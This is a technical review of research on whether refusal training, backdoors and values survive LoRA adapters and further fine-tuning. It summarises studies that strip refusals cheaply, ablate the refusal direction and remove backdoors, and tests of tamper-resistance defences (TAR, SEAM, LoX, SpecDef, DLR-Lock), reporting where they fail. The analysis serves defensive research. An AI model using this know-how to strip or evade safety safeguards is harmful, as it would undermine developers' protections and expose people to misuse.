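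The Gaperon backdoors installed in pretraining could still be removed. Removing the French backdoor also removed the German one, and removing either weakened the lower-case backdoor, which was installed later. Removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened the French and German ones. The study doesn't compare the same backdoor installed in pretraining and in fine-tuning, so it can't establish which method makes a backdoor last longer.

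To predict these side effects, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activity of each model component. They then compared the pattern of changes with the pattern from removing the other backdoor directly. The more alike the two patterns were, the lower the other backdoor's attack success rate. In the Llama and Qwen models, the average rank correlation was about 0.9. The success rate usually stayed high until the patterns were quite similar, then dropped sharply.

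All eight triggers consisted of three rare words, and Bouger and colleagues point out that the models may have learned to ignore that general form. If so, a trigger of a different length or type could survive removal. They propose a vaccination-like defence, in which a developer plants known backdoors and then removes them, hoping to remove an attacker's unknown ones too. The same effect is a risk for an owner who wants to protect an installed behaviour, because somebody who removes a different behaviour may weaken the owner's without knowing it exists, particularly if the two have similar triggers.

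Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that takes less compute than pretraining. De la Fuente and Conmy compared two releases of the Qwen model that had been trained on the philosophy of impermanence. One was only fine-tuned on example answers, while the other was first midtrained on synthetic documents about the philosophy. They then gave both models the same harmless training by continuing to train an adapter. At their worst points, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement in behaviour and the midtrained model had lost 39%. Each figure comes from one run, but the gap is large.

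They also found that mixing in some of the model's own answers to unrelated requests improves fine-tuning itself. The table gives the misbehaviour rate in the test scenarios and the score on the hard science questions.

| Training | Misbehaviour | Science score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen) | 40–46% | 70% |
| Philosophy answers only | 2–3% | 48% |
| Philosophy answers, then ordinary ones | 41% | 71% |
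| Both mixed together from the start | 4% | 69% |

Ordinary answers restored the science score in either order, but erased the behaviour when they came last. The row for ordinary answers last comes from a separate series of runs, so the exact size of that effect relative to the others is uncertain. De la Fuente and Conmy report that behaviour from the mixed recipe also survived later training better than behaviour from the philosophy answers alone. Mixing added only about 3,000 examples, so it is an easy choice for an owner who can't afford to repeat pretraining.

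An owner can also leave knowledge out during pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues study this by filtering the training data instead of teaching the finished model to refuse. The earlier capacity argument implies that it should be harder to supply missing knowledge with an adapter than to switch off a refusal.

### Delivering safety training as an adapter

One good reason to install a safeguard with LoRA, despite its apparent fragility, is that it can preserve the model's reasoning ability. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests by full fine-tuning can make it worse at reasoning, an effect researchers call the safety tax. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. The models trained with adapters became about as safe as those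 trained with full fine-tuning, and their scores on mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the original ones.

Rank 1 was enough for refusal, and on competition mathematics it gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than higher ranks. The choice of layers mattered more than the rank. Adapting only the middle 16 of the 14-billion-parameter model's 48 layers worked nearly as well as adapting all of them, but adapting only early or late layers did noticeably worse. In most layers, full fine-tuning for the same purpose produced weight changes with a stable rank of 40 to 100. Much of that change was evidently unnecessary for refusal, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman think it interfered with the weights responsible for reasoning.

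They support this with a theorem about a single linear matrix that already performs one task and then learns another from a separate set of inputs. Let r be the adapter's rank, r_new the rank the new task needs, and q the stable rank of the old task's solution. If r is at least r_new, and under some further conditions on noise, the error on the old task is at most about

C(r − r_new)/q

where C is the error of a matrix that outputs only zeros. Suppose the new task needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 16. If q is 118.5, the error is at most 13% of C. If q is 15.5, the limit rises to 97% of C, which is hardly any guarantee. In the same setting, full fine-tuning forgets the old task completely. The theory favours LoRA when the safeguard is simple and the ability worth preserving is spread over many directions.

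It also implies that the method won't always work. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model without special reasoning training, LoRA no longer offered a good balance between safety and usefulness. They suggest that following simple instructions uses fewer directions than reasoning does, though this model is also smaller than the others.

The experiments did not include further training of the safe models, so the results don't show how long the refusals would last under it. If a safeguard changes each weight matrix only by a rank-1 update, another rank-1 adapter could in principle cancel it exactly. The low rank that preserves the model's reasoning may also make the safeguard easier to remove.

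Whoever runs the model can detach a safeguard kept in a separate adapter, without having to cancel it. This arrangement makes sense for an owner who runs the servers and lets users supply only their own adapters, because the owner can mount the safeguard on every request and replace it without retraining the base. But a user's adapter adds its own delta to the safeguard's, so the owner still has to test the two together. Once other people have the base weights, they can run the model without the safeguard.

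Merging an adapter into the base model keeps anyone from simply detaching it, but Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) that merged low-rank changes can sometimes be separated from the base again. For weights that will leave the owner's control, full fine-tuning with ordinary examples mixed in seems the better starting point, provided it doesn't degrade the model's reasoning.

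## Judging whether refusal training survives an adapter

Most developers who release a chat model train it to refuse harmful requests, and many people have tried to remove those refusals. *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) was an early demonstration that an adapter could do this. Meta had invested heavily in safety training for Llama 2-Chat, and the underlying Llama 2 was the most capable model with downloadable weights when it was released. With one graphics card and less than $200, Lermen and colleagues trained an adapter that reduced the model's refusal rate to about 1%. On a set of 783 harmful questions, the original model refused 744 and the adapted model refused 5.

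The adapter did not noticeably damage the model's general ability. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 62% to 63%. The adapter also reduced refusals of requests about copyright, a subject outside its training data, so it apparently weakened refusal in general rather than topic by topic.

Lermen and colleagues hoped that developers might one day guarantee that a model would withstand adapters up to a certain rank. The earlier capacity estimates suggest this would be difficult for refusal, since even a rank-1 adapter has more than enough capacity to remove it.

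The experiment covered only a few models and mainly counted refusals, but a model can stop refusing without giving good answers.

### How TamperBench works

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test. It applies nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Six kinds train the model on harmful material, four with adapters and two by updating all the weights. Two more train it on harmless text, one with an adapter and one without. The last leaves the weights unchanged and alters the vectors the model computes from the prompt.

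A single failed attempt to remove refusal training is weak evidence that it is durable, because someone can change the settings and try again. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran 40 trials for each combination of model and training method, using an automated search to choose the settings. They reported the trial with the highest harmfulness score among those that stayed within a capability limit.

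The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, a benchmark in which a language model reads each answer to a harmful request and judges whether it is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The score runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully detailed and convincing answer. The mean depends on both how often the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were, so a mean of 0.81 is not an 81% compliance rate. Across the harmful kinds of tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about 10% of requests, but its mean score was 0.85 rather than about 0.90 because some of its other answers scored below 1.

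The capability limit allowed each model to lose at most 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5%. Without this limit, the search sometimes selected models too damaged to be useful. In one case, full fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B appear highly harmful but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

MMLU-Pro was a reasonable stand-in for general ability in the tests by Hossain and colleagues. When its score fell by 10% or more, scores for mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions each fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases. Still, one exam can't cover every ability, and they used only 560 of its questions.

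### Adapters did as much damage as full fine-tuning

The harmfulness score averaged 0.81 across the 21 models after harmful training with an ordinary adapter and 0.82 after full fine-tuning on the same kind of material, so the adapter's low rank gave refusals almost no protection. The most effective kind of tampering, which also used an adapter, averaged 0.84. Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, including five with added defences.

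The main experiment only covers models of up to 8 billion parameters. In preliminary runs on larger models, harmful adapter training brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models of the same families. Hossain and colleagues ran only 30 trials for each and used different training data from the main experiment, so the exact differences mean little. But these runs give no sign that refusal training survives any better in larger models.

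A higher score does not necessarily mean that the model refuses less. After harmful training, the smallest and largest Qwen3 base models refused at nearly the same rate, 12% and 10%, but the smallest scored 0.76 and the largest 0.84. The smallest model scored lower because its answers were worse, not because it was more resistant to tampering.

The score also depends on which model judges the answers. When Hossain and colleagues switched judges, the mean for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.85 to 0.76. Comparisons between kinds of tampering scored by the same judge are therefore more trustworthy than any single score.

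TamperBench's judge rates how specific and convincing an answer is without checking whether the instructions would work, so a small model can score high with wrong answers. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that refusals fail under tampering, but much weaker evidence about how much the resulting model would help someone cause harm. That depends mostly on the knowledge in the base model, and TamperBench did not test the strongest open-weight models.

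### Harmless adapters can weaken refusals too

An owner may worry more about customers who mean no harm. In TamperBench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a mean harmfulness score of 0.35 after the two kinds of harmless training. But that score comes from the same search for the worst result, which an ordinary customer wouldn't carry out. The harmless training data was also passages from books, and most people don't train adapters on those.

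Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, give a better idea of what happens by accident. They trained 138 versions of eight chat models on harmless data, 120 of them with adapters that all used the same recipe, and counted how many harmful requests each version answered. The training data was either instruction-style, with varied requests and direct answers, or task-style, with school mathematics problems or medical exam questions.

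The table gives the share of harmful requests that four of the models answered. The ranges cover different datasets and repeated runs.

| Model | Before training | Adapter, task data | Adapter, instruction data | All weights, instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% | 34–59% | 54–84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 1.4–3.8% | 23–34% | 41–71% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 22–28% | 46–92% | not tested |
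| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 0.3–1.0% | 13–22% | not tested |

The kind of training data made a large difference. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B refused before training and after training on mathematics, but after training on general instructions it began to lay out a plan, even though none of those instructions were about crime. This is probably because harmful requests resemble harmless ones, so an adapter that learns to start every reply with direct help tends to do the same when the request is harmful. Mathematics problems look much less like such requests.

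The distinction is unreliable, because training OLMo-2-13B on mathematics raised the share of harmful requests it answered by 23 to 35 percentage points. Repeating the same training with a different random seed typically changed the result by 5 points, and once by 26. Testing one adapter therefore gives an owner only a rough idea of how another of the same kind will behave.

Adapters did less harm than full fine-tuning here, unlike in the deliberate attacks. These adapters had a rank of 16 and changed only the attention matrices. Most public adapters also change the feed-forward matrices, so they might weaken refusals more than those in the table.

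### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

Removing refusal is easier than adding knowledge, mainly because refusal training leaves the knowledge in the base model's weights. Cao and colleagues found that even the model's ability to recognise a harmful request survives further training on harmless data. For each original model, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied these probes unchanged to the further-trained versions. At the last word of the request, the probes separated the two groups as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests.

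The change came later, at the last position before the answer begins. In the versions whose refusals had weakened, the distance there between harmful and harmless requests was a median of 38% of the distance in the original model, compared with 87% in the other versions. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side. Harmless training had apparently left the model able to recognise harm but weakened the link between recognising it and refusing.

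The result was less clear for requests from sources that weren't in the probes' training data. At the last word of those requests, the versions with weakened refusals kept 84% of the original separation. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Still, these findings count against the idea that the models had lost the information about which requests are harmful.

If refusal fails because the knowledge is still there, an owner might try to delete the knowledge from the finished model. Proud and Fram (2026) tried several ways of doing this in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?", and to give a wrong place name if somebody removed the refusals. Both versions refused all 159 test questions. But when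 Proud and Fram asked yes-or-no questions about a list of possible answers, the models picked the right answer in 91% of the cases where it was on the list, compared with 96% for the untouched model.

This result isn't as strong as it looks, because the weaker model that drew up the lists did about as well over all 159 questions on its own. Proud and Fram's attempt to remove the ability to program in Perl gives clearer evidence. In five runs, they substantially reduced that ability without much damage to neighbouring skills. After training on eight examples, all five models regained at least half of what they had lost. A model could hardly learn a programming language from eight examples, so the skill must have been suppressed rather than erased.

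Keeping knowledge out of a model can be more durable than removing it later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared removing medical knowledge after pretraining with filtering medical text out of the pretraining data. Further training could rapidly undo the removal, while filtering held up better. They also combined filtering with pushing the model away from medical text throughout pretraining. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

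That is a small model, and its loss on medical papers is only a rough guide to how well it could use medical knowledge. But the result fits the earlier capacity argument. The owner's strongest option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. This also keeps that knowledge from legitimate users, and it doesn't help with a model that is already trained.

### Refusal depends largely on one internal direction

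A single change can remove much of a chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, across topics from weapons to fraud. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal depended largely on one direction in each model's internal vectors. The models refused far fewer harmful requests when this direction was removed, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

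This is close to the best case for a low-rank adapter, because cancelling an effect that passes through few output directions takes little rank. It may also explain why Lermen and colleagues' adapter reduced refusals about copyright without being trained on copyright requests. In the models that Cao and colleagues studied, harmful and harmless requests moved much closer together along this direction when refusals weakened. If refusals of all kinds of harmful request rely on the same signal, training a model to refuse more kinds will not necessarily make any of the refusals harder to remove.

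Refusal involves more than a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including some that were too vague to answer or beyond its abilities. Each set had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them increased refusals in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models phrased their refusals.

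When Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models refused few harmful requests but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of vague or impossible requests. An adapter that removes safety refusals may therefore leave other kinds of refusal partly intact, and a test that mixes these kinds could make the safeguard look more durable than it is.

### Values and character traits may last longer

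Refusal may be unusually fragile. It often comes from a fairly short stage near the end of training, and it can depend on a very narrow signal. Several studies from 2026 looked at broader traits, such as honesty or how a model weighs competing values. None was designed to compare adapters with full fine-tuning, so their evidence is only indirect.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, trained values into models with up to 3 billion parameters from the start of pretraining. They added short first-person reflections to about 10% of the documents. In each reflection, an imagined assistant commented on the text according to a written set of principles. For comparison, they trained other models without reflections, or with reflections only near the end of pretraining. All the models then had the same chat training.

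Minder and colleagues next trained the finished models on chemistry teaching material. Every model became much less likely to refuse harmful requests. The success rate of one set of these requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Every model's values also weakened, but the models with early reflections still followed the principles best and made the safest choices in moral dilemmas. They kept this advantage when the researchers suppressed the refusal direction, which made all the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

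The best model kept its lead over the others but still got worse, which is a weaker result than if its behaviour had not changed. The models were also small, and Minder and colleagues measured values by which of several options a model gave the highest probability. A model that favours the honest option on such a test may not act honestly in a long task.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which examines how pretraining text about AI affects models' later behaviour, reports greater stability. After further harmless training on about 1.9 million conversations, the finished models generally behaved as well or as badly as before. This fits de la Fuente and Conmy's finding that midtraining made behaviour more durable.

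One possible reason is that character traits take shape early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions for traits form early in the pretraining of the OLMo-3 models. The same directions could still strengthen or weaken those traits in the finished chat models. Later training seemed to adjust existing traits rather than create new ones. Even so, if one direction is enough to control a trait, a low-rank adapter may be able to learn to control it too.

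Training at a late stage may also make broad traits more durable. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction, then trained it to give bad medical advice. Its score on three broader tests of alignment fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through any reinforcement learning. The benefit might therefore come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from rewarding these traits.

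The medical results are less encouraging. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model with the rewarded traits lost 0.31, only slightly less than the comparison model's 0.35. The earlier training had limited how far the damage spread, but did little to protect the behaviour the harmful training targeted. None of these teams ran a search like TamperBench's for the training most likely to remove a trait, so there is still no good evidence that a model's values would survive an adapter made to change them.

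## Protecting the base model against later adapters

Besides choosing how to install a behaviour, an owner can change the base model to make the behaviour harder to remove with later training. Most methods for this come from research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The owner has to do all the work before release, because afterwards other people choose the training data, the learning rate and how long to train.

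A method for protecting the base model could prevent removal of the trained behaviour, meaning that no practical amount of training would produce a model that is both harmful and capable. Or it could only increase the resources that removal takes. Most of the evidence so far is for this weaker effect.

### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Its inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker would. Its outer loop measures how well the safeguard survived in that copy, then adjusts the original weights to improve the result. Both loops repeat hundreds of times, with different simulated attacks.

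The objective is to minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over attacks. L_TR is low when the safeguard still works after the attack. L_retain is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal vectors for that text have changed little. The two λs set the balance between resistance to attack and general ability.

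Computing the exact gradient would require tracing how each original weight influenced all 64 steps of the attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Suppose one weight is 1.0 and the simulated attack moves it to 1.6. If the gradient of L_TR at 1.6 is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, TAR lowers the original weight by 0.2, to 0.8.

How well the defence works depends heavily on the choice of L_TR. Tamirisa and colleagues tried the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, so that the tampered copy would do badly on harmful text. The model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which it quickly fell. For dangerous knowledge, they got better results by rewarding entropy, which trains the tampered copy to spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words.

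Without protection, Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answered 70.5% of the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Guessing scores 25%. RMU, an earlier method of removing knowledge, lowered the model's score to 31%, but further training brought it back to 65% on average across 26 attacks. With TAR, the score was 28% before the attacks and 35% after them. TAR also lowered scores on questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

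TAR was much less effective at protecting refusal. After tampering, 64% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 73% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR's resistance to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA, was uneven, so adapters are one of its weaknesses. They attributed this unevenness to TAR's sensitivity to which attacks it simulates.

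Booster is a simpler related method that simulates only one harmful training step. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes it as penalising how much that step lowers the loss on harmful answers. The penalty is proportional to L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′), where L_h is this loss and θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the simulated step. The hope is that a model that learns little from the first harmful step will also learn slowly from later ones.

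### Making harmful training damage the model

SEAM, from *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), is designed to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability, so that the attacker is left with a useless model, rather than to stop the training from working.

The mechanism is the same gradient arithmetic that predicts whether ordinary training weakens a backdoor. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, every harmful step makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. SEAM therefore minimises their cosine similarity,

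L_sd = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

For the gradients (−2, 1) and (1, 0.5) from the earlier backdoor example, L_sd is −0.6. Its lowest possible value is −1, which occurs when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

The full objective is L_ul + aL_up + bL_sd, with a = 1 and b = 0.01 in the experiments. L_ul rewards a high loss on harmful answers, so an attacker has to train the model further and damages it more in the process. L_up trains the model to refuse, which also preserved its general ability. Minimising L_sd directly would require second derivatives, which take far too much computation for a language model. SEAM estimates their effect by shifting the weights very slightly and computing the gradients again. Training takes about three times as long as it would without L_sd.

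On Llama-2-7B, SEAM lowered scores on four general tests by less than one percentage point, and the protected model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as the original. When Wang and colleagues trained the protected model on 1,000 harmful examples at a high learning rate, its average score on the general tests fell from 51% to below 30%, which is close to random guessing on some of the tests. At low learning rates, it kept its abilities and stayed mostly harmless. The attacks included fine-tuning with LoRA.

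Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the harmfulness score exceeds 10% and the general score stays above 30%. They built the protection from seven categories of harm and attacked with the remaining ones. The gentlest attack narrowly succeeded, with a harmfulness score of 11.7%, compared with 27.1% for the unprotected model, and a general score of 49.7%.

The self-destruction also depends on what else is in the training data. When harmful examples made up 20% of an otherwise harmless dataset, the general score didn't fall. The harmfulness score stayed at 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the unprotected model, so in this case the protection came from resistance rather than collapse. Wang and colleagues leave attacks designed to preserve the model's abilities for future work.

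Self-destruction also deters an attacker less when they use an adapter, because detaching the adapter undoes the damage. The attacker loses one training run and can try again with other settings.

### Strengthening the directions that carry safety

LoX (Low-Rank Extrapolation) requires no training. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, take the delta D that safety training added to a weight matrix and enlarge its strongest directions. If P is the matrix before safety training, the new matrix is

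W_LoX = P + D + cU_kU_kᵀD

The columns of U_k are the k strongest output directions of D, and c sets how much to add. In the earlier example, where D has 4, 2 and 1 on its diagonal, setting k = 1 and c = 1.25 changes the 4 to 9 and leaves the other entries the same.

To choose k, Perin and colleagues looked for the smallest number of directions that made the model about as safe as all of D did. For LLaMA-2-7B, six directions per matrix were enough. This is further evidence that a low-rank change can account for most of a model's tendency to refuse, which helps both LoX and anyone trying to remove that tendency.

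The table gives attack success rates for this model after five kinds of later training.

| Later training data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| Examples giving the model an obedient persona | 84% | 42% |
| Openly harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

After training on mathematics, the LoX model solved 36.5% of the problems, compared with 37.1% without LoX, so the protection hardly interfered with learning.

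LoX makes the safety delta larger without increasing its rank. In the example, a rank-1 adapter can still cancel the strongest direction and leave the 2 and the 1, as before, but it now needs a spectral norm of 9 instead of 4. This should help against brief or gentle training and help less as training gets stronger, which is roughly what Perin and colleagues found. With higher learning rates and more passes through the Dolly data, their most helpful model had an attack success rate of 33% with LoX and 60% without it. For mathematics at the highest learning rate, LoX didn't help.

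Results on other models were mixed. On a version of LLaMA-2 with less safety training, LoX raised attack success from 69% to 81% after the obedient-persona training. On two versions of Mistral-7B, Alpaca training still produced attack success rates of 77% and 66%, only three points lower than without LoX. Setting c too high also makes the model write nonsense, so Perin and colleagues had to reduce it to 0.5 for one Mistral model.

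### Making all training slow or unstable

The methods so far try to obstruct harmful training specifically. Another approach makes the model hard to train on anything. It exploits the fact that the direction in which the loss curves most sharply limits the learning rate for every direction. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss is ½(10,000u² + v²). One step of gradient descent multiplies u by 1 − 10,000η and v by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. If η is above 0.0002, u overshoots zero by more at every step and training diverges. At η = 0.0001, u reaches zero in one step, but v takes about 7,000 steps to halve. If the loss were ½(u² + v²) instead, a learning rate of 0.1 would halve v in seven steps.

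*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the maximum curvature of a network's loss has a lower bound that depends on the spectral norms of its weight matrices. An owner can therefore increase the curvature by increasing those norms. The paper's algorithm, SpecDef, multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers by a huge number, then inserts a matrix that divides them by the same number. For example, if a layer's weight matrix is diagonal with entries 4, 2 and 1, SpecDef might change the 4 to 4,000 and insert a diagonal matrix with entries 0.001, 1 and 1. The product is unchanged, so the model gives the same answers. Even with a multiplier of a billion, scores on general tests changed by at most one point.

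With a multiplier of 10,000, attempts to teach Llama-3.1-8B the biological knowledge it had been made to forget wrecked the model at all five learning rates, usually within about ten steps. Adapters also failed on a model with 20 billion parameters. But at a multiplier of 1,000, the lowest learning rate brought the 20-billion-parameter model to the attacker's target in about 16 steps instead of 580, although at least one of the runs badly damaged the model. Larger singular values also produce larger gradients, so SpecDef with too low a multiplier can speed up the training it is supposed to prevent.

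SpecDef also blocks harmless training, which makes it useless to an owner who wants customers to train adapters. Nor can it stop an attacker who understands it. Rosati and colleagues prove that making the model k times larger lets an attacker reduce its largest singular value from M to the k-th root of M. If M is a million, tripling the model's size reduces the value to 100. The owner can raise M with no added effort, but the increase in size the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of M. On a model with 360 million parameters, undoing a multiplier of ten million took a roughly tenfold increase in size, which lengthened each training step from 2.7 seconds to 7.5.

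Under fairly standard assumptions, the result applies to any method that works only by slowing convergence. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods, including their own, can't provide security against a determined attacker.

### Layers that cost more to train than to run

A model that is answering a question can discard the output of each layer as soon as the next layer has used it. A model in training has to keep those outputs, or compute them again, because the gradient depends on them. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, exploit this difference. Their method, DLR-Lock, was developed at Apple and replaces each feed-forward block of a model with a long chain of thin layers. Each layer computes

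h_{i+1} = h_i + s_iU_iσ(V_i norm(h_i))

where norm rescales the vector h_i, V_i compresses it to r numbers, σ is a non-linear step, U_i expands the result to full size and s_i is a trained scale. Each link therefore looks rather like a LoRA adapter with a non-linear step in the middle. For Qwen3-0.6B, with r = 32, the chain has 140 to 150 links and about as many parameters as the block it replaces. The owner first trains each chain to imitate its block, then trains all the chains together to reproduce the original model's predictions.

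The imitation is good but not perfect. Locking lowered the model's score on MMLU from 40.3% to 36.8%, and on a set of easy science questions from 55.9% to 50.7%. It also slows the model. With purpose-built software, the most strongly locked version of Qwen3-8B took 22% longer than the unlocked model to read a prompt of about 32,000 tokens, and more than twice as long when the same amount of text was split into prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Shorter chains run faster but provide a weaker lock.

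Sakamoto and colleagues tested the lock by fine-tuning both versions of the small model on encyclopaedia articles. The locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the original to reach its own best loss, and it never reached the original's best loss. Each token also took 4/3 times as much computation, so fine-tuning the locked model took at least 4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4 times as much computation overall. In unoptimised software it took 109 times as much GPU time, but they say this overstates what a competent attacker would need.

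LoRA does little to reduce this overhead, because the gradient still has to pass back through every link in the chain to reach the adapters in earlier layers. None of the learning rates tested closed the gap with the unlocked model.

A 6.4-fold increase is modest when the original cost is small. It would raise the cost of Lermen and colleagues' refusal-removing adapter from less than $200 to less than $1,300. Sakamoto and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker with a budget similar to the owner's could convert the chains back into ordinary blocks, and that one conversion would unlock the model for everyone.

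They are sceptical of using training to find weights that resist training, because the attacker has the same gradients as the owner. They tested the idea on a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits, using gradient descent to search for weights that gave the same outputs but were hard to fine-tune. It never found any, although such weights exist and can be constructed directly by rescaling the layers, as SpecDef does. A toy network can't settle whether training works for TAR, Booster or SEAM, but larger tests of defended models have also been discouraging.

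### How defended models held up in outside tests

Researchers who propose these methods choose the attacks used to test them, whereas TamperBench searches for the settings that make each attack most harmful within a capability limit. Hossain and colleagues used it to test five publicly released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including one protected by TAR. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

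The TAR model's lower harmfulness score is hard to interpret. TamperBench's capability limit is relative to each model's own starting score, and the TAR model started much lower. Its harmfulness score may have been lower partly because it wrote worse answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. Two reduced MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.1, yet harmful training still brought average harmfulness to at least 0.70. Four others, including Booster, made a difference of 0.04 or less on two of the models.

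The default settings may have been a poor fit for these models, so Hossain and colleagues searched for better ones for Booster and a version of TAR. They tuned both against a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples, then searched again for the attack settings that did the most damage. Against the weakened attack, Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against full-strength LoRA training, every combination still reached a score of at least 0.82.

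The success on Qwen still matters, because a customer's dataset with a few bad examples probably resembles the weakened attack more than the strong one. The protection can therefore be valuable against careless customers even if it doesn't stop someone who is trying to remove it.

TamperBench did not include SEAM, LoX, SpecDef or DLR-Lock, so most of the favourable evidence for those four comes from their developers. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) also found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that protection against fine-tuning does not necessarily stop direct edits to the weights.

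### Why protection wears off with more training

Zloczower and colleagues offer a general explanation for these failures. They reviewed fifteen defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker. Some make refusals stable under small changes to the weights or internal vectors. Others scramble the information about harmful requests that the model holds at release. TAR and Booster prepare the model for a short simulated attack, and SEAM ties harmful gradients to ordinary ones. Nothing maintains these protections once other people train the model.

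SEAM's two gradients oppose each other at the released weights, but several hundred steps of training change both the weights and the gradients, which may no longer be opposed. TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps, and its objective doesn't directly cover what happens at step 3,000.

To test the prediction, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained LoRA adapters on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates, and measured harmfulness during training with the StrongREJECT judge. Scores rose in all 72 runs on defended models, by an average of 0.37. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, practically the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

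One defence, VAA, held on one model. During safety training, it perturbs the model's parameters and gives extra weight to the examples on which the model does worst. The defended version of the chat model Zephyr-7B never exceeded a harmfulness score of 0.07, but it started with a general-ability score of 0.43, compared with 0.66 for undefended Zephyr. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.24 by the end of training, but general ability fell from 0.46 to 0.26, which would not count as a successful removal under any reasonable capability limit.

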